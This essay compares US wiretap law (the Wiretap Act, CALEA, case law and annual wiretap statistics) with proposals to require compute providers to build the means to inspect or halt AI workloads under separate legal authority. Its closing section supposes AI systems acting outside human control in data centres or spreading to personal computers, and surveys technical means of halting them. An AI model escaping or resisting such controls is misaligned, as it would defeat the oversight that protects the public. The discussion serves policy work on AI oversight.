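# Separating the ability to oversee AI computing from the legal authority to use it

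## What does it mean to separate an ability from the authority to use it?

A telephone company owns the switches that connect its customers' calls and, with suitable equipment in them, can listen to any line. In the United States, however, it has no general permission to do so. Under the U.S. Code (2023), its staff may intercept a call when necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights or property, but the company may monitor lines at random only for quality checks. A detective who wants to hear a suspect's calls normally needs a judge's order. The order gives the detective permission but not the equipment, which the company has but may not use for the police until the order arrives.

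Oversight of the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle follow the same pattern. The companies that run the data centres where developers train and operate AI systems would build and keep the means to inspect or stop a customer's computing. Separate laws would determine who may order them to use those means, and on what grounds. For telephones, this arrangement rests on two statutes that Congress passed 26 years apart.

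### The two wiretap statutes

The Wiretap Act, Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, became law on June 19, 1968. Congress passed it after investigations and published studies found extensive wiretapping by government agencies and private individuals, without legal approval or the consent of the people on the line, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. The Act bans unauthorised interception by officials and private parties, but a judge may authorise an interception for up to 30 days if investigators show probable cause that it will reveal evidence of a listed offence. The U.S. Code defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. The Act addresses the authority to wiretap, rather than the ability, by setting out when a tap is lawful.

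The Wiretap Act originally had no provision on whether telephone companies must help with a lawful tap. Soon after it took effect, the FBI asked a local company for leased lines and connections to carry out an authorised tap. The company refused, and in 1970 a federal appeals court sided with it. Two months later, Congress added a duty to assist, which applied to a company's existing network. The House Committee on the Judiciary noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) that no court had decided whether companies must also design their networks so that a tap would work.

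The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on October 25, 1994, when mobile phones and features such as call forwarding were getting in the way of court-approved wiretaps. It requires telecommunications carriers, meaning companies that transmit or switch communications for the public, to ensure that their equipment can isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government. In 2005 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, extended the law's coverage to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. CALEA requires carriers to make wiretaps possible but does not give the government authority to conduct them. The House committee wrote that the bill "will not expand that authority", referring to the existing power to wiretap. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* make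 both interception and delivery depend on "a court order or other lawful authorization", which has to come from another law.

### Capability duty, triggering authority and activation

In practice, a system that separates ability from authority has three parts. A *capability duty* is a legal duty to build and maintain a technical ability, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use that ability. *Triggering authority* is the law, and the official decision made under it, that permits or requires using the ability in a given case. *Activation* is the act of switching the ability on, together with the person or system that does it.

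American wiretapping divides these parts between the carrier and the courts. The carrier must have the capability to intercept communications, but the authority to use it normally comes from a judge, after law enforcement applies for an order. The carrier then activates the interception. Under the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* provision, an interception within the carrier's switching premises requires both lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own officers or employees. The House committee noted that police therefore cannot start a tap inside the switch remotely or on their own. Some carriers pay outside firms to conduct interceptions, but the FCC still holds the carrier responsible for compliance.

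One organization can hold both the ability and the authority. A cloud company that suspends a customer for breaking its terms of service has built the tool, made the decision and carried it out. A government agency with its own connection into a data centre, and a statute letting it act on its own judgment, would hold both triggering authority and activation, and the data centre's owner might never learn of a particular use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would divide them. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu said the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to slow or stop them, and would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to give the order. The bill had not passed by November 26, 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported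 that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress takes over.

The allocation matters because every handover from one body to another gives someone a chance to refuse. A judge can turn down a weak application, and a carrier's employee can ask to see the order. If the body that decides can also activate the ability itself, the employee loses that chance. Handovers also take time, which is the usual argument for merging the parts in an emergency. The Wiretap Act normally requires *prior review*, meaning that a judge or other independent body approves the use of the ability beforehand. In certain emergencies, however, specially designated officials may begin a tap first, provided they apply to a judge within 48 hours. This is *later review*, an independent examination after the use has begun or ended.

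### Four combinations

Since ability and authority come from different places, either can exist without the other.

| | Authority present | Authority absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability present** | A judge has signed an order, and the carrier's switch can isolate the suspect's calls. | The same switch stands ready on a day when nobody holds an order for any line. |
| **Ability absent** | Police hold a valid order, but the mobile network has no free capacity for another tap. | A cloud company cannot read a customer's encrypted data, and no court has told it to try. |

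Ordinary lawful wiretapping requires both the ability to tap and the authority to do it, and the number of wiretaps can change while the equipment stays the same. Federal and state courts reported 24 percent fewer authorised wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, according to U.S. Courts' account of the *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The drop did not reduce carriers' duty to be able to carry out taps.

CALEA came from complaints by law enforcement agencies that they had the legal authority to conduct surveillance but lacked the technical ability. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 instances in which federal, state or local agencies had run into technical problems with surveillance. Limited capacity on mobile networks caused 54 of these problems, and in another 33 instances investigators could not capture the digits a person dialled at the same time as the sound of the call. The count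 came from an informal survey of the agencies that wanted the problem fixed, so it is better evidence that such failures happened than of how common they were. Many of the failures were partial, and an agency might still get some of what its order allowed.

When neither the ability nor the authority exists, nobody can abuse the ability or use it in an emergency. Some people would choose this for private communications, and a new technology may end up this way if a legislature declines to impose a capability duty.

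CALEA deliberately creates ability without authority for nearly every line, nearly all the time. This is the least secure of the four conditions, because the switch can intercept calls whether or not a judge has signed an order. An employee can activate a tap without one, and so can an intruder who finds a way in. A legislature can also later widen the authority to use equipment that carriers have already installed. Separation therefore depends on safeguards against unauthorised use, such as requiring an employee to act, keeping a record of each use, or the prospect of punishment.

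### Compute providers, inspection and halts

In AI computing the nearest counterpart to the carrier is the *compute provider*, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that runs data centres and supplies computing power to AI developers. Developers often rent because a data centre for advanced AI, which in 2024 already meant tens of thousands of specialised chips, costs so much to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts companies that use their own data centres internally, so that a developer cannot escape oversight on the grounds that it is not a customer. Whereas a telephone carrier taps other people's calls, a company that is both provider and developer would hold the means of overseeing its own work, and the employee who has to switch them on would work for the company under examination.

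CALEA does not appear to cover compute providers as such. The U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* chapter excludes "information services", which include offering the capability to store, transform or process information via telecommunications. Renting out computing power seems to fit that definition. Wiretapping is therefore only an analogy, and applying similar requirements to compute providers would take new law.

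One of the two abilities at stake is *inspection*, which means looking at a customer's computing. It can be shallow or deep. A shallow inspection might cover only who the customer is, how many chips it has used and for how long. A deeper one might also cover power consumption and the traffic between machines, which can help show whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. The deepest inspection covers the content of the work: the code, the data and the model itself. Telephone law makes a similar distinction. CALEA treats information about a call, such as the number dialled, separately from what the callers say, and the Wiretap Act's definition of interception covers only the contents.

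A *halt* means slowing, suspending or shutting down a workload (a single computing task, such as one training run), a model or a whole data centre. Unlike an inspection, which yields information and can leave the work running, a halt interrupts the work and need not reveal anything about it. CALEA has no equivalent. It requires carriers to enable interception unobtrusively and with minimal interference to the customer's service, whereas a halt is meant to interfere. The person on a tapped line is not supposed to notice, so somebody else has to check that the tap is lawful. A customer whose training run stops will notice quickly and can object, but by then the interruption has already caused some loss. Wiretap law is therefore a fairly close precedent for inspections but a much looser one for halts.

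The ability to halt a model can also depend on the ability to inspect it. When Heim and colleagues surveyed the technology in 2024, providers could easily cut off a customer's account and routinely did so, but they could not single out one model to stop without looking directly at the customer's code or data. To halt one dangerous model, a provider might therefore have to do a deep inspection first or else shut down everything the customer runs.

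Compute providers already have part of both abilities because their business needs them. They meter each customer's use for billing, collect names, payment details and internet addresses, and can suspend accounts. They normally cannot inspect a customer's code and data, because they design their services to prevent it.

Encryption can keep the contents hidden even from a provider that has a court order. Similarly, CALEA does not require a telephone carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. Heim and colleagues described "confidential computing", which relies on protected areas of hardware, as a possible way around the problem. With further development, it might let a customer prove a particular fact about a workload without revealing the rest.

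Their proposal for records separates ability from authority in nearly the same way wiretapping does. They argued that in many cases providers should collect and keep information internally and give it to governments only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. They also allowed for rules requiring providers to report large training runs without a request. Such a rule differs from a wiretap because the legislature or regulator decides once for every customer above the threshold, and no judge or official has to justify looking at a particular customer.

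A division on the CALEA model would keep that case-by-case decision. It would require compute providers to maintain the capability for inspections, halts or both, but leave other law to authorize each use. That law would have to specify who may decide, what they must show and who reviews the decision. The capability would always exist for every customer, not just the few under suspicion, and its limits would have to bind the government that imposed the duty as firmly as they bind an employee or a hacker. The question is whether such a capability can exist and be used only through specified legal process.

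## How does US wiretap law keep the two apart?

CALEA attaches a legal condition to the ability to wiretap in the same provision that creates it. Section 103 of the Act (47 U.S.C. 1002) requires carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications, provide "call-identifying information" (such as the numbers dialled) where it is reasonably available, deliver both to the government, and do all of this unobtrusively. The first three duties each depend on a court order or other lawful authorisation, and the fourth covers only "authorized" interceptions.

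The carrier has to isolate one line, so it could not comply by sending the police a copy of all its traffic and leaving them to find the suspect's communications. The fourth duty also requires carriers to protect the privacy and security of communications the government is not authorised to intercept, as well as information about the tap itself.

Section 103 also limits what police can get from the same equipment when they have weaker legal authority. A *pen register* records the numbers that a line dials, and a *trap and trace device* records the numbers that call it. Police can get permission for these more easily than for a wiretap. A mobile carrier has to work out roughly where a phone is before it can connect a call, so its data about the call could also reveal the caller's location. When police have only pen register authority, the call-identifying information they receive must not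 include anything that might disclose the subscriber's physical location, beyond what the telephone number itself suggests.

Under a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements*, the Attorney General estimates how many interceptions, pen registers and trap and trace devices government agencies may run at the same time, and carriers must be able to handle that number. Under CALEA, law enforcement agencies cannot dictate a particular network design or forbid a new service. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as complying.

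### The carrier's own check

Section 105 of CALEA (47 U.S.C. 1004) prevents police from starting a tap in the switch without the carrier's staff. The FCC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the employee who switches on the tap to have two permissions. The first is "appropriate legal authorization", meaning the court order or another legal basis. The second is "appropriate carrier authorization", meaning clearance under the company's own procedures for supervising staff who assist the police. The employee may not switch on the tap with only a valid order or only a manager's approval.

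The employee's review of the order is fairly narrow. The FCC's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) required carriers to check that an authorisation "is what it purports to be", that they can technically carry it out, and that it is detailed and accurate enough to follow. An employee can therefore catch a forged order or one that gives the wrong number. The FCC did not ask carriers to reconsider whether the judge had enough evidence, although it noted that other statutes might require closer scrutiny.

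Each carrier must appoint a senior officer or employee to be responsible for these controls, and police must be able to reach that person or another contact at any hour. For every interception, the carrier must keep a signed record of:

- the telephone or circuit number, and the date and time the tap began
- the officer who presented the authorisation, and the person who signed it
- the type of interception
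- the carrier's employee who oversaw it

The duty to keep a record covers interceptions made "with or without appropriate authorization". An employee who helps with an illegal tap is unlikely to record it, but the omission is itself a violation. The person overseeing the tap must complete the record at the time or within a reasonable period afterwards.

The FCC first told carriers to keep these records for ten years. In July 1999, before the rules took effect, it changed this to a "reasonable period", which each carrier now sets for itself. The Wiretap Act requires the recordings and court papers to be kept for at least ten years. A carrier could therefore discard its record of who switched on a tap long before the recording is destroyed.

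Carriers must also tell the affected law enforcement agencies about any unlawful surveillance on their premises and any leak of a lawful tap to unauthorised people. The FCC had proposed that carriers report to the Commission as well, but it left this out of the final rule. If the police carried out an unlawful tap, the carrier might therefore report it to the agency responsible.

The Commission does see each carrier's policies. Carriers file them before they begin service, and again within 90 days of a merger or a change to the policies. The FCC can order corrections and impose penalties. It prescribes no format, however, and the FCC's *CALEA System Security and Integrity (SSI) Policies & Procedures Plan* (2024), a checklist for carriers, explains how they can ask for confidential treatment. In 1999 the regulator declined to "micro-manage" company policies, so the quality of the check depends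 a good deal on the carrier. (It returned to section 105 in 2025, over how far the section obliges carriers to secure their networks.)

### One wiretap, from application to notice

Suppose an FBI agent wants to tap a suspected cocaine trafficker's mobile phone. This would be a typical case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists narcotics as the most serious offence in 51 percent of wiretap applications.

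The U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires a senior Justice Department official to authorise the application before the agent can go to a judge. The Attorney General can authorise or refuse it, as can a short list of other officials, down to specially designated deputy assistant attorneys general. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Applications*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, notes that an order to intercept phone calls or face-to-face conversations can rest only on offences listed in the statute, such as drug trafficking. For electronic communications, such as text messages and email, any federal felony is enough.

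The application then goes to a judge, in writing and under oath. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires a full account of the facts, including the offence, the phone line, the kind of conversation the agent expects to hear and the suspect's identity, if known. The agent must also state whether other methods have failed, or why they would probably fail or be too dangerous. In a drug case, those methods might include following the suspect or sending in an informant.

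To grant the order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed offence, that the tap will pick up communications about it, and that the suspect uses the line or the line is otherwise linked to the offence. The judge must also accept the explanation about other methods. The suspect does not take part, so nobody argues against the order, but the judge can demand more evidence, narrow the order or refuse it. The government can appeal a refusal. It could also try another judge, but the application must disclose every earlier request the applicants know of involving the same people or lines, and what each judge decided.

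If the judge agrees, the order names the suspect, the line, the offence, the agency and the period. At the government's request, it also directs the carrier to provide the technical help needed, and the agency pays the carrier's reasonable expenses. This step links the two statutes, because a judge may also use the order to enforce CALEA against a carrier that has not built the ability the law requires.

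The order then reaches the carrier's designated employee, who checks it, signs the record and activates the tap. The employee can send back an order that looks forged or that the carrier cannot carry out as written. The Wiretap Act's procedure expressly lets a carrier ask the court to change or cancel only one kind of order, a "roving" order, which follows a suspect whose actions could defeat a tap on any one line. The carrier must argue that it cannot help in a timely or reasonable way.

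The law also gives the employee strong reasons to cooperate with a valid order and to refuse an invalid one. The U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024) bars lawsuits against a carrier for giving help in accordance with a court order. Anyone who intentionally intercepts communications without authority can face up to five years in prison, and the victim can sue for damages. A carrier that reveals a lawful tap can also be liable for damages, unless legal process requires the disclosure and the carrier first notifies the Attorney General or the local chief prosecutor.

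Once the tap is running, the agents have to *minimise* it, which means limiting how much they intercept of conversations that the order does not cover. This matters because a tap on one suspect also picks up everyone who talks to that person. The California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report California 2025* describes a Los Angeles wiretap that picked up 39,864 communications involving about 2,479 people. Only 3 percent of the communications were incriminating, although the tap led to the seizure of about 324 pounds of methamphetamine. The judge may require progress reports but does not have to, and no judge listens along to check that agents are minimising.

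The authorisation ends when the agents have what they were looking for, or after 30 days at most. The 30 days start when the interception begins or ten days after the order, whichever comes first. To continue, the government must apply again and report what it has obtained from the tap, or explain why it has obtained nothing. The judge must then make the same findings as before. Each extension can last up to 30 days, and the statute does not limit their number. A federal wiretap in the Central District of California that ended in 2025 had ten extensions and lasted 330 days.

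When the period ends, the agents must immediately make the recordings available to the judge, who seals them. If the seal is missing, prosecutors cannot use the recording in court unless they can satisfactorily explain why. Within 90 days, the judge must have the people named in the order served with a notice stating that the order existed, what period it covered and whether the government intercepted anything. Other people whose conversations the agents heard receive notice only if the judge thinks it is in the interest of justice. The judge can postpone notice if the government shows good cause.

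The trafficker can object only after the tap has finished. If there is a trial, the prosecution must hand over the order and the application at least ten days beforehand. The defendant can then ask the court to exclude the evidence, which is called *suppression*, on the grounds that the interception was unlawful, the order was defective on its face or the agents did not follow it. The Wiretap Act gives this right for phone calls and spoken conversations but not for electronic communications such as text messages. For those, the defendant has to argue that the interception violated the Constitution. This gap is significant because phone calls and other voice interceptions by wire accounted for only 49 percent of the taps installed in 2025.

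Finally, judges and prosecutors report the wiretap to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which sends Congress an annual summary. According to U.S. Courts, judges' reports are due by the end of January and prosecutors' by the end of March. Some reports arrive late. The office had no matching data from prosecutors for 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported authorising in 2025, and some of those prosecutors may have withheld their reports to protect continuing investigations.

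### Easier access for less intrusive surveillance

In American law, the government must generally show more to justify more intrusive surveillance, and wiretap orders have some of the strictest requirements. Much of this system dates from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which added rules for stored data and pen registers.

| Legal process | What it reaches | Who decides | What the government must show |
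|---|---|---|---|
| **Subpoena** | Basic subscriber records, such as a name and payment details | An investigator, prosecutor or grand jury | Relevance to an investigation |
| **Pen register order** | Numbers dialled and similar data, as they are sent | A judge, who must approve a properly certified request | A government lawyer's certification that the data is likely to be relevant |
| **Court order for records** | More detailed account records | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material |
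| **Search warrant** | Stored content, such as old emails | A judge | Probable cause |
| **Wiretap order** | The content of communications as they are sent | A judge, after a senior prosecutor approves the application | Probable cause, a qualifying offence and the inadequacy of other methods |

The pen register is the clearest contrast with the wiretap. A judge signs both orders, but for a pen register the government's lawyer only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. If the certification is in order, the judge must grant the request without weighing the evidence behind it. A law can therefore require a judge's signature without giving the judge much to decide. The annual wiretap count also omits most pen registers, because it includes them only when agents use them alongside a reportable wiretap.

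The FBI can get some records without a judge's approval. In a national security investigation, it can send a business, such as a phone company or a bank, a written demand for certain customer records, called a *national security letter*. The letter cannot be used to listen to calls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the FBI made 29,203 such requests in 2025. Judges authorised 1,735 criminal wiretaps that year. The figures measure different things, and one person can be the subject of several letters, but they suggest that agencies use a power much more often when nobody outside has to approve it first.

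Foreign intelligence surveillance falls under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court that meets in secret. To get an ordinary FISA surveillance order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. It does not need to show that the tap will reveal a listed crime. The target will probably never learn of the surveillance unless the government wants to use the results in a legal proceeding. Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, the court approves general rules and procedures, and intelligence agencies choose the individual foreign targets themselves.

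Carriers use the same CALEA equipment for both routes. The switch works in much the same way for either, so the carrier's record of each interception has to state whether it was for a pen register, a trap and trace, a Wiretap Act order or a FISA order.

### What "other lawful authorization" lets in

The FCC's rules define CALEA's phrase "court order or other lawful authorization" to include authorisation under the Wiretap Act's emergency provision or "any other relevant federal or state statute". Congress can therefore create a new legal basis for activating a tap by passing a separate law, without amending CALEA or requiring any change to equipment.

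The emergency provision is the most familiar way to start a tap without a judge. Specially designated officers can use it if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury, a conspiracy that threatens national security, or a conspiracy typical of organised crime. They must need the interception before they could get an order, and have grounds on which a judge could grant one. They must then apply for an order within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the tap must stop at once, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the person named in the application receives a notice. An officer who misjudges an emergency therefore risks losing the evidence and alerting the suspect. In an emergency, CALEA also lets the carrier decide whether to allow monitoring on its own premises, if there is no other way to do it.

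A *written certification* requires no such follow-up. Section 2511(2)(a)(ii) of the Wiretap Act lets a carrier help with surveillance if it has either a court order or a signed statement from the Attorney General or one of the officials who can act in emergencies. The statement must say that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all the statutory requirements, and that it needs the specified help. It must also say what the carrier should do and for how long. If it seeks help with foreign intelligence under a statute, it must identify the provision.

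In a certification, officials tell the carrier that some other law already permits the surveillance, and the carrier is protected from lawsuits if it cooperates on those terms. The certification does not itself make unlawful surveillance lawful. The carrier has little means of checking the officials' claim, since the government holds the facts of the investigation, and little reason to try, since it is safe from liability either way. This route into the switch depends more than any other on the honesty and legal judgement of the officials who want the tap, which is why the use of certifications after 2001 became controversial.

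Other exceptions depend on someone's consent. The police need no order to record a call if one of the people on it agrees, and the annual report does not include these recordings. The owner of a computer system can let investigators intercept an intruder's communications on that system if the communications are relevant to a lawful investigation. This exception does not cover anyone the owner knows has a contract for access to the system, so a company could not use it to let investigators intercept its ordinary customers' communications. A separate exception allows American providers to carry out foreign governments' interception orders under certain international agreements without breaking the Wiretap Act.

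Congress did limit the exceptions by making the Wiretap Act, the law on stored communications and FISA together the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, as FISA defines it, and of intercepting domestic communications. An official who wants a tap must therefore find authority in one of these laws.

### How often judges refuse

Judges very rarely turn down a wiretap application. The 2025 report lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 873 from federal judges and 862 from state judges, as well as 1,242 extensions. Its written summary gives no number for refusals, though the statute requires the courts' office to report how many orders judges granted or denied. California's judges approved all 317 applications they received in 2025 and all 309 requests for extensions.

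The pattern is an old one. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table that the privacy group compiled from the courts' figures, lists authorisations and refusals for every year from 1968 to 2018. The yearly numbers add up to 73,006 authorised wiretaps and 44 refusals, or about one refusal for every 1,660 applications. (The totals printed in the table are slightly lower because they leave out 2018.)

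Critics see this as evidence that judges defer to the police. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) described the 2015 figures, which showed 4,148 requests and no refusals, as "overwhelming deference to law enforcement". California's justice department offers another explanation, that prosecutors apply only after deciding that a wiretap is necessary and legally justified. This is probably partly right. An application needs a senior official's approval and a sworn account of the whole investigation. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, so agencies have good reason to drop weak cases early.

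Two counts of applications to the secret FISA court give some idea of what a refusal rate can miss. The Justice Department counts final applications, and by that count the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight of the orders. But the government normally has to send the court a proposed version at least seven days earlier. The courts' own count starts from these proposals and also includes physical searches. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. It therefore changed or rejected 39 percent of the proposals, while the Justice Department's count shows no refusals.

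Ordinary judges may intervene less often. They handle many other kinds of case besides wiretaps, and the Wiretap Act does not require the government to submit a draft a week in advance. In California, judges modified or amended only 11 of the 317 orders in 2025. Six of those were in Ventura County, which reported changes to all its orders, so counties may differ in what they record as a change.

The number of wiretaps also depends much more on how many the agencies request than on how many judges refuse. Reported authorisations fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025. In the last year of that period, the Drug Enforcement Administration's total fell from 1,157 to 416, a larger drop than the net national decline that year. The agency said this was because it had cleared a backlog the year before.

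A refusal rate near zero could mean that prosecutors screen their cases carefully or that judges sign whatever they receive. To tell which, we would need a count of the applications that judges sent back, narrowed or persuaded prosecutors to drop. The FISA court has published roughly that kind of data, but the federal wiretap report doesn't include it.

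## Why build the ability before anyone may use it?

A government can wait until investigators need help that only one company can give, and then ask a judge to order that company to help, rather than making companies prepare for surveillance or shutdowns in advance. American judges have often issued such orders under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other decisions. CALEA instead requires telephone carriers to be ready before any order arrives. Outside telephone networks, investigators still had to seek help case by case, and their disputes with companies show the problems that building the ability in advance is supposed to fix.

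### Ordering help one case at a time

In March 1976 a federal judge in New York allowed the FBI to put pen registers on two telephones that agents believed an illegal gambling business was using. The New York Telephone Company told the agents which wires served the phones but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to monitor the phones from out of sight. It advised them to run their own cables from the apartment instead. The agents searched nearby for four days but found no place where they could do this without alerting the gamblers.

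In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a judge could compel the phone company to help the FBI. The majority thought that the company was closely connected to the case, since its lines were being used for the suspected crime, and that helping would not burden it much. The company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, the FBI would pay, and the work would not disrupt its operations. The majority added that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on outsiders. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected that Congress had never given judges this power, and warned that arbitrary police powers can grow from a first step that seems only minimally intrusive.

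The judges in the case relied on an ability that a company already had, but getting access to it still took time. The original order allowed at most 20 days of monitoring. The company tried and failed to get the order put on hold, and it provided the lines 21 days after the judge issued the order. Another judge extended the monitoring period.

The second dispute concerned a phone link built into some luxury cars, which connected drivers to a call centre for emergencies, directions and breakdowns. If a customer reported the car stolen, the company running the service could open the link silently and listen to the thieves. The FBI realised that it could use this feature to bug a suspect's car, and obtained court orders requiring the company to turn it on. The company obeyed the first 30-day order, resisted the next one until the judge insisted, and then appealed.

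In *The Company v. United States*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2003) held for the appeals court that the Wiretap Act's duty to assist covered the company, because it served the driver and was uniquely placed to help. But the court reversed the order because the Act requires assistance to involve "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and listening in this car shut the service down. While the link was open for the FBI, the buttons for directions and roadside help did nothing. The emergency button, or an airbag going off, only sounded a tone on the open line, and an agent might not have been listening at that moment because of the duty to minimise interception.

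Judge Richard Tallman dissented. He read "a minimum" as the least interference possible, which the company had achieved, and pointed out that nobody in the car was known to have tried to use the service during the surveillance.

The FBI had probable cause and a judge's order, and the company had equipment that could carry it out, but the equipment's design made the order unlawful. Berzon noted that the company might be able to redesign its system so that the other services kept working while the FBI listened. She contrasted the Wiretap Act, which did not require such a redesign, with CALEA, which requires carriers to design for unobtrusive interception. A system with a different design might pass the court's test, and Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003), citing the New York Times, pointed out that the ruling left open the possibility of police listening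 through cars in future.

In the third dispute, Apple had no existing ability that the government could use. After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, on December 2, 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The FBI had a search warrant but not the passcode, and ten wrong guesses could make the phone erase its data. On February 16, 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help by writing software that would remove these protections.

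In a court filing, Apple (2016) argued that earlier orders to unlock phones had relied on "existing means" of access, whereas this one would make it create software that weakened its own product. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees most of their time for two to four weeks, according to TechRadar's *Apple goes on the offensive against US authorities in iPhone case*. The government considered this a modest burden for so large a company and stressed that the software would run on only one phone. Apple replied that another prosecutor would seek a similar order within "a matter of days", according to ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*.

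The two sides also disagreed about what CALEA implied. Apple argued that Congress had already decided which companies must build access for the police, and had left companies like Apple out. Even a telephone carrier does not have to create a way to decrypt messages if it doesn't already have one. The government answered that CALEA governs how carriers prepare for live interceptions, and does not limit a judge's power over data stored on a phone. Two weeks after the San Bernardino order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (2016). A commentator at the legal site Just Security thought the main legal question in such cases would probably be whether CALEA and related laws implicitly ruled out these orders.

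The San Bernardino court never decided the dispute. On March 21, the day before the hearing, prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. The FBI had the data a week later, nearly four months after it seized the phone.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) found that the FBI had told the truth when it said it could not open the phone. But one FBI unit worked closely with a vendor that was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, and the unit's chief began contacting vendors only days before prosecutors went to court. He said he had understood that his unit's classified tools were not allowed in criminal cases. Within five weeks, the government no longer needed Apple's help.

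Waiting for a court order is therefore slow, and it may produce nothing if the company has no suitable equipment. The benefit is that the government must explain each time why it needs this company's help and how much work that would involve. In the iPhone case, the government's stated need did not last. Under a duty to build in advance, the legislature decides the question of need once for every company covered, before there is a particular case to test it against.

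### The FBI's case for CALEA

In 1976, FBI agents could ask for the pair of wires that led to a suspect's apartment. A mobile phone has no such pair, and call forwarding can divert a call before it reaches the suspect's line. By the early 1990s, the FBI was arguing that changes like these would make valid court orders impossible to carry out, even with a willing carrier. The 1970 duty to assist did not clearly require companies to redesign their networks.

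The FBI's evidence, an informal survey from 1994, supported the general complaint better than it supported the claim that digital switching was defeating taps. Many of the failures came from a lack of capacity on mobile networks, which a carrier could fix by adding more of the equipment it already had. The case for a permanent duty on every carrier also depended on a forecast that networks would keep changing in ways that blocked taps, which a count of past failures could not prove.

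Critics limited the duty to build but did not stop it. The House Committee on the Judiciary said earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications services, which it considered impractical and more than the police needed. The final bill covered telecommunications carriers and excluded information services, which the committee said included internet service providers. The committee called the narrower scope "important from a privacy standpoint", and Apple later quoted that passage against the FBI.

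Encryption was another limit. A 1991 Senate bill stated that companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of communications when it had proper authority. By 1994 the FBI had given this up, at least for CALEA. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether the CALEA bill would hold back encryption, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said that encrypted data would be "my problem" and that the bill only required companies to hand over the data as they had it.

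### Preparing to halt AI

People now make the same argument for early preparation about AI, but to prepare for an emergency rather than a criminal investigation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the technical means governments might need to stop dangerous AI work, from tracking chips to shutting down the factories that make them. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They conclude that this technology "must be developed before it is needed".

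Their examples of an emergency include an AI system acting outside human control in a data centre and one that an attacker is using for a large-scale cyberattack. A court could hardly handle either the way the judge tried to handle the iPhone. Apple estimated that it would need at least two weeks to write software for a single phone, and the legal argument had lasted five weeks when the government withdrew. An AI system carrying out a cyberattack could do most of its damage in that time.

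How much this matters depends on the kind of halt. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, and they rate data-centre controls as technically ready. They give a low readiness rating to controls built into chips, which did not exist even as working prototypes in 2025. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread to large numbers of personal computers.

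The need for years of preparation is clearest for precise tools and weakest for crude ones. A compute provider can already cut off a customer or shut down a building, but it would need more time to develop a way to stop one dangerous model while everything else keeps running. Even a crude shutdown takes some ordinary preparation, because someone on duty has to know how to do it and whose order to accept.

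Another reason to build early is that governments may not agree on when to call a halt until it is too late to build the means to carry it out. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. If the equipment were in place by then, leaders would only have to decide whether to use it. Separating ability from authority could make building early easier to accept, since people who disagree about when a halt would be justified might still agree that one should be possible.

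Congress set rules for wiretapping before it required carriers to build the ability to do it, so wiretapping is not a precedent for building first and agreeing later. When Congress passed CALEA, the Wiretap Act had governed the use of taps for 26 years, and judges, prosecutors and carriers all knew what a valid order looked like. A halt mechanism built without a similar law would have no settled rules for its use. In an emergency, officials would have to write those rules while already able to stop a large part of the AI industry. Legislators could avoid this by passing the mechanism and the rules together, as the AI Kill Switch Act would do, but they would then have to agree on what triggers a halt, which building first was meant to postpone.

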